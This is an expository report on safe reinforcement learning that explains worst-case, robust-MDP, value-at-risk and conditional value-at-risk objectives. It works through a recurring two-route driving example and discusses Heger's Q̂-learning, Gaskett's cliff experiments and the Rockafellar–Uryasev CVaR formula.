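# Worst-case and conditional value-at-risk objectives for safe reinforcement learning

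## Costs, policies and two meanings of safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called a reward if higher is better or a cost if lower is better. Over many attempts it shifts towards actions that improve the total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists applications including robotics, data-centre cooling, finance, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models on human feedback.

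The total that the agent improves is normally an average over many runs, which can look good even when one run in a hundred ends in disaster. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem and a separate one, that an agent can do damage while it is still learning. Two proposals change the objective and leave most of the learning method alone. A worst-case objective picks the policy whose largest possible cost is smallest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is milder and averages the cost over only the worst few per cent of outcomes. Stating either objective exactly requires a model of the decision problem.

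### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each transition has a cost c(s, a, s′). For a delivery van, the state might be the junction where it stands, the action the next turn, and the cost the minutes until the next junction.

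A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call a policy Markov if the action depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if it may also depend on all earlier states and actions. Using the history does not lower the optimal average cost. The overview chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a standard MDP always has a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

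Fix a policy and a starting state, and a run produces a sequence of costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The discounted cost of the run is

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite: if no step costs more than c_max, then C cannot exceed c_max/(1 − γ). It also makes late costs count for less, and this matters for safety whatever the objective. With γ = 0.95, a crash that costs 200 at step 50 adds only about 15 to C.

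C is a random quantity. Two runs of the same policy from the same state will usually have different totals because their transitions differ. Ordinary reinforcement learning summarizes the distribution of C by its mean. The value V^π(s) is the mean of C over runs that start in s and follow the policy π.

Values obey a recursion. The cost of a run is the first step's cost plus γ times the discounted cost of the rest, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So

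V^π(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · ( c(s, π(s), s′) + γ V^π(s′) ).

This is the Bellman equation. The lowest mean that any policy can reach, V*, satisfies the same equation with a choice of action in front:

V*(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( c(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ).

Value iteration can solve the second equation. It starts from any guess for V*, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Once V* is found, a policy that takes the minimising action in every state is optimal.

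All of this assumes that P is known. Otherwise, an agent has to learn from the transitions it experiences. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the mean cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each transition, it moves that estimate slightly towards c + γ minₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the observed cost plus the lowest current estimate from the new state, discounted by γ. Over many visits, these updates average over the observed transitions, which replaces the explicit sum over s′.

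### Two routes

Suppose a driver makes the same trip every day and can choose between two roads.

| Route | Cost of a trip | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0.95 |
| B | 60 | 0.04 |
| B | 200 | 0.01 |

Route B's mean cost is 0.95 × 5 + 0.04 × 60 + 0.01 × 200 = 9.15, so a driver who minimises the average takes B. Over a hundred trips, B costs about 915 and A costs 1,000. To reduce the total by 85, the driver accepts, on average, four trips at 60 and one at 200. This is probably worthwhile if the 200 represents a long delay. If it represents a collision, most people would want to reconsider, but a driver who minimises the mean can express that concern only by raising the 200.

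The same trip illustrates the Bellman equation. Suppose route B is clear with probability 0.95 and otherwise leads into a jam, where the driver incurs a cost of 60 with probability 0.8 and 200 with probability 0.2. We ignore discounting because the trip is so short. The value of the jam is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 88, and the value of B at the start is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 88 = 9.15, as before. The calculation at the start uses only the jam's mean cost, not the distribution behind it. The recursion therefore takes little computation, but it discards the information about rare disasters.

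*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this attitude risk-neutral, which is the standard term. A risk-neutral driver would rank a third road that cost exactly 9.15 every day equal to B, though hardly anyone would call the two equally safe. Wang and Chapman say a key limitation of the risk-neutral approach is that it ignores everything except the mean, when a designer might care about other quantities, such as the variance or the mean in the upper tail.

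Sources differ in their signs and in their use of α, so this report follows two conventions throughout. First, outcomes are costs, so smaller is better. A reward is a negative cost. Maximising mean reward is therefore the same as minimising mean cost, and the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the two formulations as interchangeable. However, changing the sign reverses the distribution, so bad outcomes are low rewards but high costs. Second, α is the fraction of worst outcomes that are averaged. The result is the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. On route B, α = 0.05 selects exactly the trips that cost 60 or 200. Papers that write 0.95 often mean α = 0.05 in this convention.

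### Chance and ignorance

The driver's costs are uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance, since even someone who has the table above can't tell which day will bring the 200. The second is ignorance, since a real driver has no such table and must estimate the probabilities from past trips.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of methods that maintain a probability distribution over possible worlds, uses two experiments to separate chance from ignorance. The first runs a fixed policy several times in a single MDP, where the total varies from run to run because of chance. The second draws several MDPs from the distribution over worlds still possible given the data, runs the same policy many times in each, and compares the averages, which differ because of ignorance. The literature also calls chance internal, inherent or aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance parametric, parameter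 or epistemic uncertainty.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe an automated taxi in a situation similar to the driver's. The direct road through the city centre is quickest on average but occasionally extremely slow. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings make journey times vary by chance. The system also does not know at first how busy each road is that day. It can learn this by driving more, but that does not reduce the chance variation. A very bad journey can result from both kinds of uncertainty together.

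A driver who doesn't know the true probabilities on the two routes can misjudge B without noticing. In a hundred trips on B, the driver has a 37 per cent chance of never incurring the cost of 200. If four of those trips cost 60 and the rest 5, the average so far is 7.2, and B looks much better than it is. If the true probability of the 200 were 1.5 per cent, with the 5 correspondingly less frequent, B's mean would be about 10.1, and A would be the better road even for someone who cares only about averages. The driver would still have a 22 per cent chance of making a hundred trips without a 200. Separating 1 per cent from 1.5 per cent with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 1,600 trips, more than four years of daily driving.

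Any objective that a learner computes from estimated probabilities has this problem, and it gets worse as the disaster gets rarer. Each kind of uncertainty therefore has its own cautious objectives. García and Fernández distinguish a worst case over the runs that can occur in one known world from a worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities, where a policy is still scored by its average result within each world. A policy that is cautious in only one of these ways may be reckless in the other. According to Rigter and colleagues, most earlier work dealt with one or the other, and their method applies CVaR to the total reward under both at once.

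### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

In this literature, "safe" can describe either the final policy, which the agent follows after training, or the whole course of learning. In the second sense, every policy the agent runs while collecting data must also meet the safety requirement.

García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning asks for reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so it allows safety to apply to training, deployment or both. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the constraints to hold in both. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) test separately whether their method yields a safe policy after training and whether it stays safe during training.

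The two meanings are separate because learning requires exploration, which means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not yet know well. In ε-greedy exploration, a standard method, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. A driver who has settled on route A but keeps exploring with ε = 0.1 takes route B on about 5 per cent of trips, since half of the random choices fall on A. Over a thousand trips, that makes about fifty on B and a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them costs 200. The final policy, which always takes A, never costs more than 10, so the driver is safe by the first meaning but not by the second.

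Whether the second meaning matters depends on where the learning happens. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time, so a safe final policy may be enough. For a real machine, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly in training, and calls this unacceptable. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a cleaning robot that may try out mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop on an electrical outlet. They recommend exploring in simulation as much as possible, but add that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because no simulator captures a complicated situation perfectly. García and Fernández also report that policies optimised heavily in a simulator tend to exploit its simplifications and often fail to carry over to the real system.

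An agent that learns during deployment has no separate training phase. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that while the dynamics are uncertain, every interaction is in some sense exploratory and may end in catastrophe. Some applications require the agent to be safe even while it learns. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment, where researchers have therefore imposed a safety limit at every time step.

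### Changed objectives and changed exploration

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods in much the same way. Methods in the first group change the optimisation criterion, which is the quantity the agent maximises or minimises. Those in the second keep the ordinary average as the criterion and change how the agent explores.

The first branch has four groups of criteria: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and other. Risk-sensitive criteria trade the mean against a measure of risk, such as the variance or the probability of reaching an error state, with a parameter that sets the weight on risk. Constrained criteria optimise the mean subject to limits on other quantities. The fourth group consists mostly of measures from finance, such as value at risk. In 2015 it also included CVaR, in an algorithm that had been shown to work only on an MDP with 14 states. Wachi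 and colleagues used the same four groups nine years later.

Most methods that modify exploration use outside knowledge. A designer can initialize the agent with earlier data, derive a policy from a teacher's demonstrations, or let a teacher give advice during learning. A smaller set of methods uses a measure of risk to guide the choice of exploratory actions without changing the objective.

García and Fernández acknowledge that the two branches overlap, because an agent with a different objective prefers different actions and so explores differently. Constrained methods are hard to classify, since some of them explore only among policies that already satisfy the constraints. But García and Fernández are clear that most of the changed-objective methods aimed for a safe policy at the end of learning rather than safe exploration during it.

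Amodei and colleagues instead list worst-case and other risk-sensitive criteria under safe exploration, as the first of six approaches to it. A cautious objective does steer the agent away from dangers it has already discovered, but the agent has to discover them first, so García and Fernández's placement is more accurate. On the two routes, a learner that minimises the worst cost it has seen gives up B after its first jam, and that jam may be the one that costs 200.

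## Minimising the worst possible cost

A worst-case objective, often called minimax, scores a policy by the largest discounted cost that can occur when the agent follows it. The best policy has the lowest score. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998) point out in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* that an outcome's probability makes no difference as long as it is above zero. For example, a crash that happens in one run out of ten counts the same as a crash that happens in one run out of ten billion.

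### From an average to a maximum

Write W^π(s) for the largest discounted cost over all runs that start in s and follow π. The Bellman equation for the mean averages over the next states. For W^π, a maximum replaces the average:

W^π(s) = max { c(s, π(s), s′) + γ W^π(s′) : P(s′ | s, π(s)) > 0 }.

The braces cover every next state with positive probability. The equation holds because the worst run from s has to begin with some possible transition and then continue as badly as it can from the state it reaches. The lowest worst-case cost that any policy can achieve again has a choice of action in front:

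W*(s) = minₐ max { c(s, a, s′) + γ W*(s′) : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 }.

Value iteration works on this equation as it did on the ordinary one. Changing the entries of W by at most some amount changes their maximum or minimum by at most the same amount, so each sweep still multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, use this property to treat ordinary decision problems, two-player games and worst-case problems as one family. In each, the recursion has exactly one solution, and an agent that takes the best action according to that solution is optimal.

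The agent also needs no memory, because the cost it has already incurred adds the same amount to every possible continuation and so cannot change which one is worst. It needs to plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Coraluppi and Marcus give the number of steps after which the agent can follow any fixed policy with only a small, stated error. With γ = 0.95, step costs of up to 10 and a tolerated error of 1, this number is 104.

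The recursion can be read as a game between the agent and an opponent, conventionally called nature. The agent picks an action, then nature sees it and picks the next state to make the total cost as large as possible. Nature can choose only states that the action could lead to, but it can choose the least likely of them every time.

Route A costs 10 whatever nature does. On route B, nature chooses the jam and a cost of 200, so the worst-case driver takes A. Making the 200 rarer does not change this choice. If B cost 200 on one trip in a million and 5 on the rest, its mean would be 5.0002, about half of A's, but the driver would still take A. If A had a one-in-ten-billion chance of costing 201, the driver would switch to B, even at B's original rate of one jam every twenty trips.

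Avoiding the worst case can also reduce the average return only slightly. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger, who introduced the worst-case criterion to reinforcement learning, in which two policies earn rewards (so higher is better). The first earns 311 + 2γ on average but only 44 + 2γ in its worst run, while the second earns 310 + 2γ every time. An agent that maximises the mean picks the first, which earns 1 more on average but can earn 266 less. Few people would defend that choice, and the worst-case objective avoids it without requiring a weight on risk.

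### Q̂-learning

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, also gave a learning algorithm for agents that do not know P. He called it Q̂-learning (read "Q-hat"), and it is a counterpart to Q-learning. The entry Q̂(s, a) estimates the worst cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. All entries start low, for example at zero if no cost is negative. After each transition, the agent keeps the larger of its old estimate and the new evidence:

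Q̂(s, a) ← max { Q̂(s, a), c + γ minₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) }.

An estimate rises when a new transition implies a higher cost than the current estimate, and it never falls. The estimates must therefore start low, because one that starts too high stays too high. As long as every estimate is at or below its true value, the cost implied by a new transition is too, because the observed s′ is one of the next states over which the true value takes its maximum. The estimates therefore rise towards their true values without overshooting them.

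Suppose a driver learns this way, starts with both estimates at zero, and always takes the road with the lower estimate. One trip on each road raises the estimate for A to 10 and, most likely, the estimate for B to 5. The driver then takes B until the first jam, which on average comes on the twentieth trip. Four times in five, that jam costs 60, so the estimate for B rises to 60 and the driver takes A from then on. A is the right choice, even though the driver never learns that B can cost 200.

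Q-learning averages its observations, so it needs a learning rate, the fraction by which each new observation moves the estimate. Littman and Szepesvári state the usual condition that the rates must shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Q̂-learning doesn't average, so it needs no learning rate. Once the agent has seen the worst next state, and the estimate there is correct, a single update sets the value exactly. The value doesn't depend on how often that next state occurs, so the agent does not estimate any probabilities. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) covers risk-sensitive learning of this kind with the same convergence theorem that it applies to Q-learning.

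This makes the statistical task easier, but it still takes a lot of data. A driver needs about 300 trips on B to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the 200 at least once, whereas telling a 1 per cent risk from a 1.5 per cent risk took about 1,600. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the driver would need about three million trips. Until the event occurs, the estimate is too low, so a partly trained Q̂ is not an upper bound on the cost.

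The rule that makes Q̂-learning simple also makes it vulnerable to a single faulty reading. Suppose a faulty clock records one trip on A as 600. The estimate for A jumps to 600 and stays there, so the driver always takes B from then on, even if the estimate for B is 200. In Q-learning with a fixed rate of 0.1, the same error would raise the estimate for A from 10 to 69, and fifty ordinary trips on A would bring it back to about 10.3. A Q̂-learner can't recover this way because good trips never lower its estimate. The error also spreads, because the inflated value enters the update for every state from which the agent can't avoid it.

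Ordinary measurement noise causes a similar error more slowly. If the recorded cost of each trip carries normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of a thousand readings is on average about 3.2 above the true cost. For a million readings the gap is about 4.9, and it grows without limit as readings accumulate. The old estimate for B also remains after a real improvement, such as the city rebuilding the junction where the jams occurred.

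In large problems, an approximation such as a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and its values can be too high or too low. An update that keeps the larger of two numbers will tend to keep the overestimates. In *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, Heger (1996) analysed how much performance falls when an agent acts on an approximate value function, in both worst-case and expectation-based problems. He notes that convergence to the optimal values is no longer guaranteed with function approximators.

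### Gaskett's cliff

Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 in a stochastic cliff world, a grid where the agent must reach a goal near a drop and its moves sometimes take it in an unintended direction. The agent always took the action that looked best, without random exploration. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett found that the method was extremely pessimistic, which could do more harm than good, and that the agent did not reach the goal.

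The recursion suggests why. If each move has a one in ten chance of slipping the agent a cell towards the drop, ten slips in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, and the agent will never see such a run. But once it has seen a single slip in each cell along the way, the updates chain these together and score the route as if all ten slips were certain. If every route to the goal can end in a fall under some such sequence, no route looks acceptable. The agent can then only delay the fall by backing away from the edge and staying there, which scores better because discounting shrinks later costs.

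Gaskett proposed a compromise, β-pessimistic Q-learning. It returns to the averaging update of Q-learning, with a learning rate η, but changes the value of the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η ( c + γ [ (1 − β) minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ] − Q(s, a) ).

At β = 0, β-pessimistic Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning. García and Fernández describe β = 1 as the minimax algorithm, but it takes the maximum over the agent's own next actions, whereas Heger's minimax algorithm takes it over the possible next states. A β-pessimistic agent behaves as if it might take the worst possible action at the next step, but it still averages over random outcomes.

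This raises the estimated cost of cells beside a cliff. Suppose that from one such cell, walking on costs 10 in total and stepping off the edge costs 200. A competent agent will never step off, so the cell's cost should be 10, but the estimate is 105 with β = 0.5 and 29 with β = 0.1. The agent learns to avoid places where a mistake would have a high cost, whether or not it would ever make the mistake. This might be a reasonable precaution for a robot with unreliable motors. In the experiments, β = 0.5 gave about the same level of pessimism as Q̂-learning, though the agent did reach the goal in some cases.

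### A cap on the worst cost

Coraluppi and Marcus combine the mean and the worst case differently. Their mixed objective picks the policy with the lowest mean cost among those whose worst-case cost is at or below a cap. On the two routes, a cap of 200 or more permits B, which the driver takes because its mean is lower. A cap of at least 10 but below 200 leaves only A, and no policy meets a cap below 10. The mixed objective also breaks ties between policies with the same worst-case cost. Under the pure worst-case objective, a road that cost 200 every day would be as good as B.

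To stay within the cap, the planner has to track past costs. Suppose the driver first crosses a bridge, which costs 5 or 60, then chooses between A and B, and must keep the whole trip within 210. If the crossing cost 5, the worst total on B is 205, which fits. If it cost 60, the worst total on B is 260, so the driver has to take A. The right action at the junction depends on the cost so far, so a rule based only on the current state isn't enough. The planner has to work with a cost-augmented state, which is the ordinary state together with the cost accumulated so far. For an endless horizon, Coraluppi and Marcus construct near-optimal policies by planning over a long but finite horizon, and these policies may exceed the cap by a small amount. They say that, in general, one can't get near-optimal performance from such an approximation while holding to the cap exactly.

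An older way to move between the mean and the worst case is the exponential objective, (1/λ) log E[exp(λC)], where E denotes the mean. As λ approaches 0, it becomes the mean cost, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes the worst-case cost. Intermediate values of λ do not always trade one off against the other, as Coraluppi and Marcus show with a three-action example.

| Action | Possible costs | Mean | Worst case | Exponential score at λ = 0.1 |
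|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 1.01 with probability 0.98, otherwise 0.01 or 2.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.011 |
| 3 | 1.02 always | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.020 |

The exponential objective selects action 2 because its cost has low variance, which neither the mean nor the worst case measures, even though action 2 has both a higher mean cost and a higher worst-case cost than action 1. The mixed objective can't select an action that is worse on both measures. Raising the cap on the worst-case cost never raises the optimal policy's mean cost, and every policy that no other policy beats on both measures is optimal for some cap.

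They also prove that all these unbeaten policies are deterministic. If an agent chooses between two policies by coin toss, its mean cost lies between theirs, but its worst case is the worse of their two worst cases. Random exploration has the same effect, so a driver who tries B on one trip in a thousand has a worst case of 200.

### Worst Path RL

Heger's algorithm came with no bound on the number of mistakes an agent makes before it learns to act correctly. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) provides one for a setting called Worst Path RL. The agent plays undiscounted episodes of H steps each, and knows the rewards but not the transitions. Stated in costs, the aim is to minimise the largest total that can occur in an episode. This is the limit of nested CVaR, which applies CVaR afresh at every step, as α approaches 0. The paper's bounds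 for nested CVaR contain a factor of 1/α, which makes them useless in this limit, so Worst Path RL needed a separate algorithm and proof.

The algorithm, MaxWP, records which next states have followed each state and action. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it adds the immediate cost to the highest cost estimate among the recorded next states, and for each state it selects the action with the lowest total. The agent plays the episode with that policy and adds any new next states to the record. MaxWP uses no random exploration or bonus for trying new things.

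The agent explores because its estimates err in only one direction, as in Q̂-learning. A next state it has not yet seen can only make an action look better than it is. If the agent takes an action because of such an error, it keeps taking it until the missing state turns up and the estimated cost rises. If the estimate was already right, the agent is already taking the right action.

Du and colleagues measure progress by regret. In each episode, regret is the gap between the worst-case cost of the policy the agent used and the lowest worst-case cost any policy can achieve, and they add these gaps over all episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total for MaxWP is at most of the order of

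Σ₍s,a₎ H / ( v(s, a) · p(s, a) ) · log(SA/δ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The factor p(s, a) is the smallest positive probability of any next state after taking action a in state s. The factor v(s, a) is the smallest probability of reaching that state-action pair at least once in an episode, among policies that can reach it.

The regret bound for the worst-case objective does not depend on the number of episodes. Regret bounds for the mean objective typically grow with the square root of that number, because the agent keeps refining estimates that are never exact. A worst-case agent only has to learn which transitions are possible, after which its policy is optimal and it adds no further regret.

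The constant in the regret bound can be large. If the agent reaches a state in one episode out of a hundred, and the dangerous transition there occurs one time in a hundred, the corresponding term is of the order of ten thousand episodes. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same two factors, so no algorithm can avoid them in general. Regret here measures the gap in worst-case cost rather than the damage done. On the two routes, every trip on B adds 200 minus 10, or 190, to the regret, even when the trip costs only 5. Twenty trips before the first jam add 3,800. The bound limits how often the agent runs a policy with a bad worst case, but the bad outcome can occur on any of those runs.

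The agent also can't tell when this phase is over. Du and colleagues call it "very challenging" to identify the best policy and then stop, because one cannot build confidence intervals under a minimum (or a maximum, when working with costs). They leave the problem to future work.

The maximum cost is harder to estimate from trips than the mean. If costs lie in a known range, an event with a tiny probability barely changes the mean, so an average over enough trips has a known margin of error. But the same event can determine the maximum, however unlikely it is. After 300 trips on B without a cost of 200, a driver can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of that cost is below about 1 per cent. No number of such trips can show that the probability is zero, and the worst-case objective depends on whether it is.

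If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least, say, 1 per cent, then about 300 trials of an action that never lead to a particular state are good evidence that the action cannot lead there. This extra assumption has to come from outside the data.

### Worst cases over models

The objectives so far take the worst case over random outcomes, but a robust Markov decision process takes it over transition probabilities that are not known exactly. The designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities, often called an uncertainty set or ambiguity set. The aim is to minimise the mean discounted cost under whichever member of 𝒫 makes it largest. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, worked out the basic theory in the mid-2000s.

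Suppose route B costs 200 with unknown probability q, 60 with probability 4 per cent, and 5 otherwise. Its mean cost is 7.2 + 195q, which exceeds A's 10 once q passes about 1.44 per cent. A robust driver who knows only that q lies between 0 and 3 per cent plans for 3 per cent, which gives B a mean cost of 13.05, and so takes A. With trip records, the driver can instead set the upper limit on q at two standard errors above the estimate. If ten of 1,000 recorded trips cost 200, the limit is 1.6 per cent and the driver still takes A. If 100 of 10,000 do, the limit falls to 1.2 per cent and the robust driver switches to B, whereas Heger's driver stays on A whatever the data.

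Computing robust policies is easy if the set has a property called rectangularity. It means that nature may choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, from a set 𝒫(s, a), and that no choice restricts any other. The recursion then survives with one more maximisation inside it:

V(s) = minₐ max { Σₛ′ p(s′) ( c(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ) : p ∈ 𝒫(s, a) }.

Both earlier recursions are special cases of this equation. If each 𝒫(s, a) contains a single distribution, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation. If each set contains every distribution over the possible next states, the worst distribution puts all the probability on the worst next state, and the result is Heger's recursion.

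Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. Suppose a trip passes through two junctions. In wet weather the average cost is 20 at the first and 5 at the second, and in dry weather these are swapped. The driver doesn't know the weather, but the trip has a mean cost of 25 either way. A rectangular set also allows wet weather at the first junction and dry weather at the second, so the planner guards against a mean cost of 40, which cannot occur.

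Dropping the assumption removes that excess, but the recursion then fails because the worst probabilities at the second junction depend on what nature chose at the first. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that the general problem is NP-hard, even when the task is only to compute a fixed policy's worst-case mean. They also identified an intermediate version that remains tractable, in which nature's choices may be linked across the actions available in one state but not across states. The best policy for this version may have to randomise.

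The shape of the set determines how pessimistic the result is. For a cliff experiment, *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) used a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each state and action, the worst-case model made a move towards the cliff as likely as the limit allowed. If such a slip normally has a probability of 0.1, a limit of 0.05 allows the probability to rise to about 0.21. Making the slip certain would require a limit of 2.3, or 4.6 if its normal probability were 0.01. Rare events therefore stay fairly rare in the planner's worst case, unlike in Heger's recursion. However, an event that is impossible in the original model stays impossible at any limit.

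The agent in the experiment learned its robust policy with simple Q-learning, using samples from the original probabilities, so it did not have to experience the worst world to prepare for it. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) also accounts for model uncertainty during training. It argues that a policy trained on a wrong or outdated model may do badly even when the error is moderate, especially if the environment changes over time or scarce data leave several models plausible. However, a robust policy minimises a mean within each model. If everyone agreed that the 200 has a probability of exactly 1 per cent, the robust driver would take B like any risk-neutral driver.

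### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

García and Fernández conclude that the minimax criterion is generally too restrictive, because it accounts for severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. Gaskett's cliff example supports this conclusion, as does the example of the driver who accepts double the cost every day to avoid a one-in-a-million delay.

One argument for minimising the worst possible cost is that some outcomes are bad enough to justify it. García and Fernández themselves call the criterion useful when avoiding risk is imperative, and Du and colleagues note that the worst outcome can be disastrous in clinical treatment planning. But the argument works only if some policy avoids the disaster. Where one does, as in Heger's example, optimising for the worst case will find it, perhaps without giving up much. Where every policy has some chance of disaster, which is the normal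 situation in medicine and on the road, the objective ranks a risk of one in a million no better than a risk of one in ten, because it takes into account only how bad the disaster is and, with discounting, how late it comes.

The usefulness of the worst case also depends on which outcomes the designer treats as possible. A model with normally distributed disturbances allows disturbances of any size, so its worst case carries no information. If the model instead limits how strong a gust of wind can be, the worst case can be sensible, but it is only as reliable as that limit. The criticism is therefore strongest against learners that take their list of possible outcomes from raw experience, including freak readings, and weaker where engineers can justify a bound on physical grounds.

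As a remedy, Heger proposed in later work in 1994 to ignore returns so bad that they occur with a probability below a threshold α, and to score the policy by the worst remaining return. García and Fernández call this less pessimistic than the pure worst case, since extremely rare scenarios no longer affect the policy. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the 200 drops out, so B scores 60 and the driver still takes A. With 6 per cent, the jams drop out altogether, so B scores 5 and the driver takes B.

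A similar cut-off can be applied to models. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that considers possible worlds, starting with the most credible, until they cover, for example, 95 per cent of its belief. It then maximises its mean reward in the worst of those worlds. Suppose a driver gives 50 per cent credence to q = 0.5 per cent, 30 per cent to q = 1 per cent, 16 per cent to q = 1.5 per cent and 4 per cent to q = 5 per cent. The first three worlds cover 96 per cent, so the driver plans for q = 1.5 per cent and takes A, since B's mean at that value is about 10.1. The agent can also defer to a mentor. The paper notes that such an agent seems to believe in an adversary, and that its pessimism is meant to discourage novelty.

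Both cut-offs address the complaint about absurdly rare events, but they require the learner to estimate probabilities, which Q̂-learning never had to do. A learner that ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 per cent has to tell 0.9 per cent from 1.1 per cent. Another defect of Heger's threshold is that it ignores the size of the jams once their probability falls below it, so B would still score 5 if the 200 became 20,000.

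## Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Finance has a name for the score that Heger's threshold gives a policy, value at risk (VaR). The VaR of a policy at level α is the smallest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(C) = min { v : P(C > v) ≤ α }.

A trip on route B costs more than 5 with probability 0.05, so B's VaR at α = 0.05 is 5. Route A's VaR is 10 at every level. A driver who minimises VaR at α = 0.05 therefore takes B, no matter how much a jam costs. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), Rockafellar and Uryasev call this a very serious shortcoming of VaR.

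Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs. With continuous costs the definition is simple. If a trip is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 100, the worst 5 per cent of trips cost between 95 and 100, so the VaR is 95 and the CVaR is 97.5. On route B the worst 5 per cent of trips are exactly the jams, and their average is

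(0.04 × 60 + 0.01 × 200) / 0.05 = 88.

A's CVaR is 10, so a driver who minimises CVaR takes A.

Discrete costs need more care when α doesn't fall on a boundary between outcomes. At α = 0.03, the worst 3 per cent of trips on B include all those that cost 200 but only half of those that cost 60. CVaR counts just that half, which gives (0.01 × 200 + 0.02 × 60)/0.03, or about 106.7. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that, contrary to popular belief, CVaR is not in general the average of the outcomes above VaR. Here the VaR is 60, so averaging only the trips that cost more than that would give 200, and including those that cost exactly 60 would give 88. The second method is badly wrong at α = 0.05, where the VaR is 5. Every trip on B costs at least 5, so the method averages the whole distribution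 and gives 9.15, and the driver takes B after all.

A definition that covers both kinds of cost averages VaR over all levels up to α, as in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026):

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(C) du.

When α is at least 0.05, the worst fraction α of trips on B includes all the jams, and the rest are clear trips that cost 5. The CVaR is therefore (4.4 + 5(α − 0.05))/α = 5 + 4.15/α. As α increases, the CVaR falls to 10 at α = 0.83, where the driver is indifferent between the roads, and to the mean of 9.15 at α = 1.

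| α | VaR of B | CVaR of B | Route with lower VaR | Route with lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 200 | A | A |
| 0.03 | 60 | 106.7 | A | A |
| 0.05 | 5 | 88 | B | A |
| 0.50 | 5 | 13.3 | B | A |
| 0.90 | 5 | 9.6 | B | B |

### The minimisation formula

Computing a tail average seems to require finding the tail first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this for continuous costs, and their 2002 paper extended it to discrete ones:

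CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α }.

One can read z as a budget that the driver sets aside before the trip. The formula counts z in full and multiplies any overrun by 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. Raising z by one unit adds 1 to the total but removes 1/α on each run that goes over, an average reduction of P(C > z)/α. Raising z therefore lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of runs go over, which stops being true at the VaR. There, the formula gives the VaR plus the average excess above it in the worst fraction α of runs, which equals the average cost of those runs.

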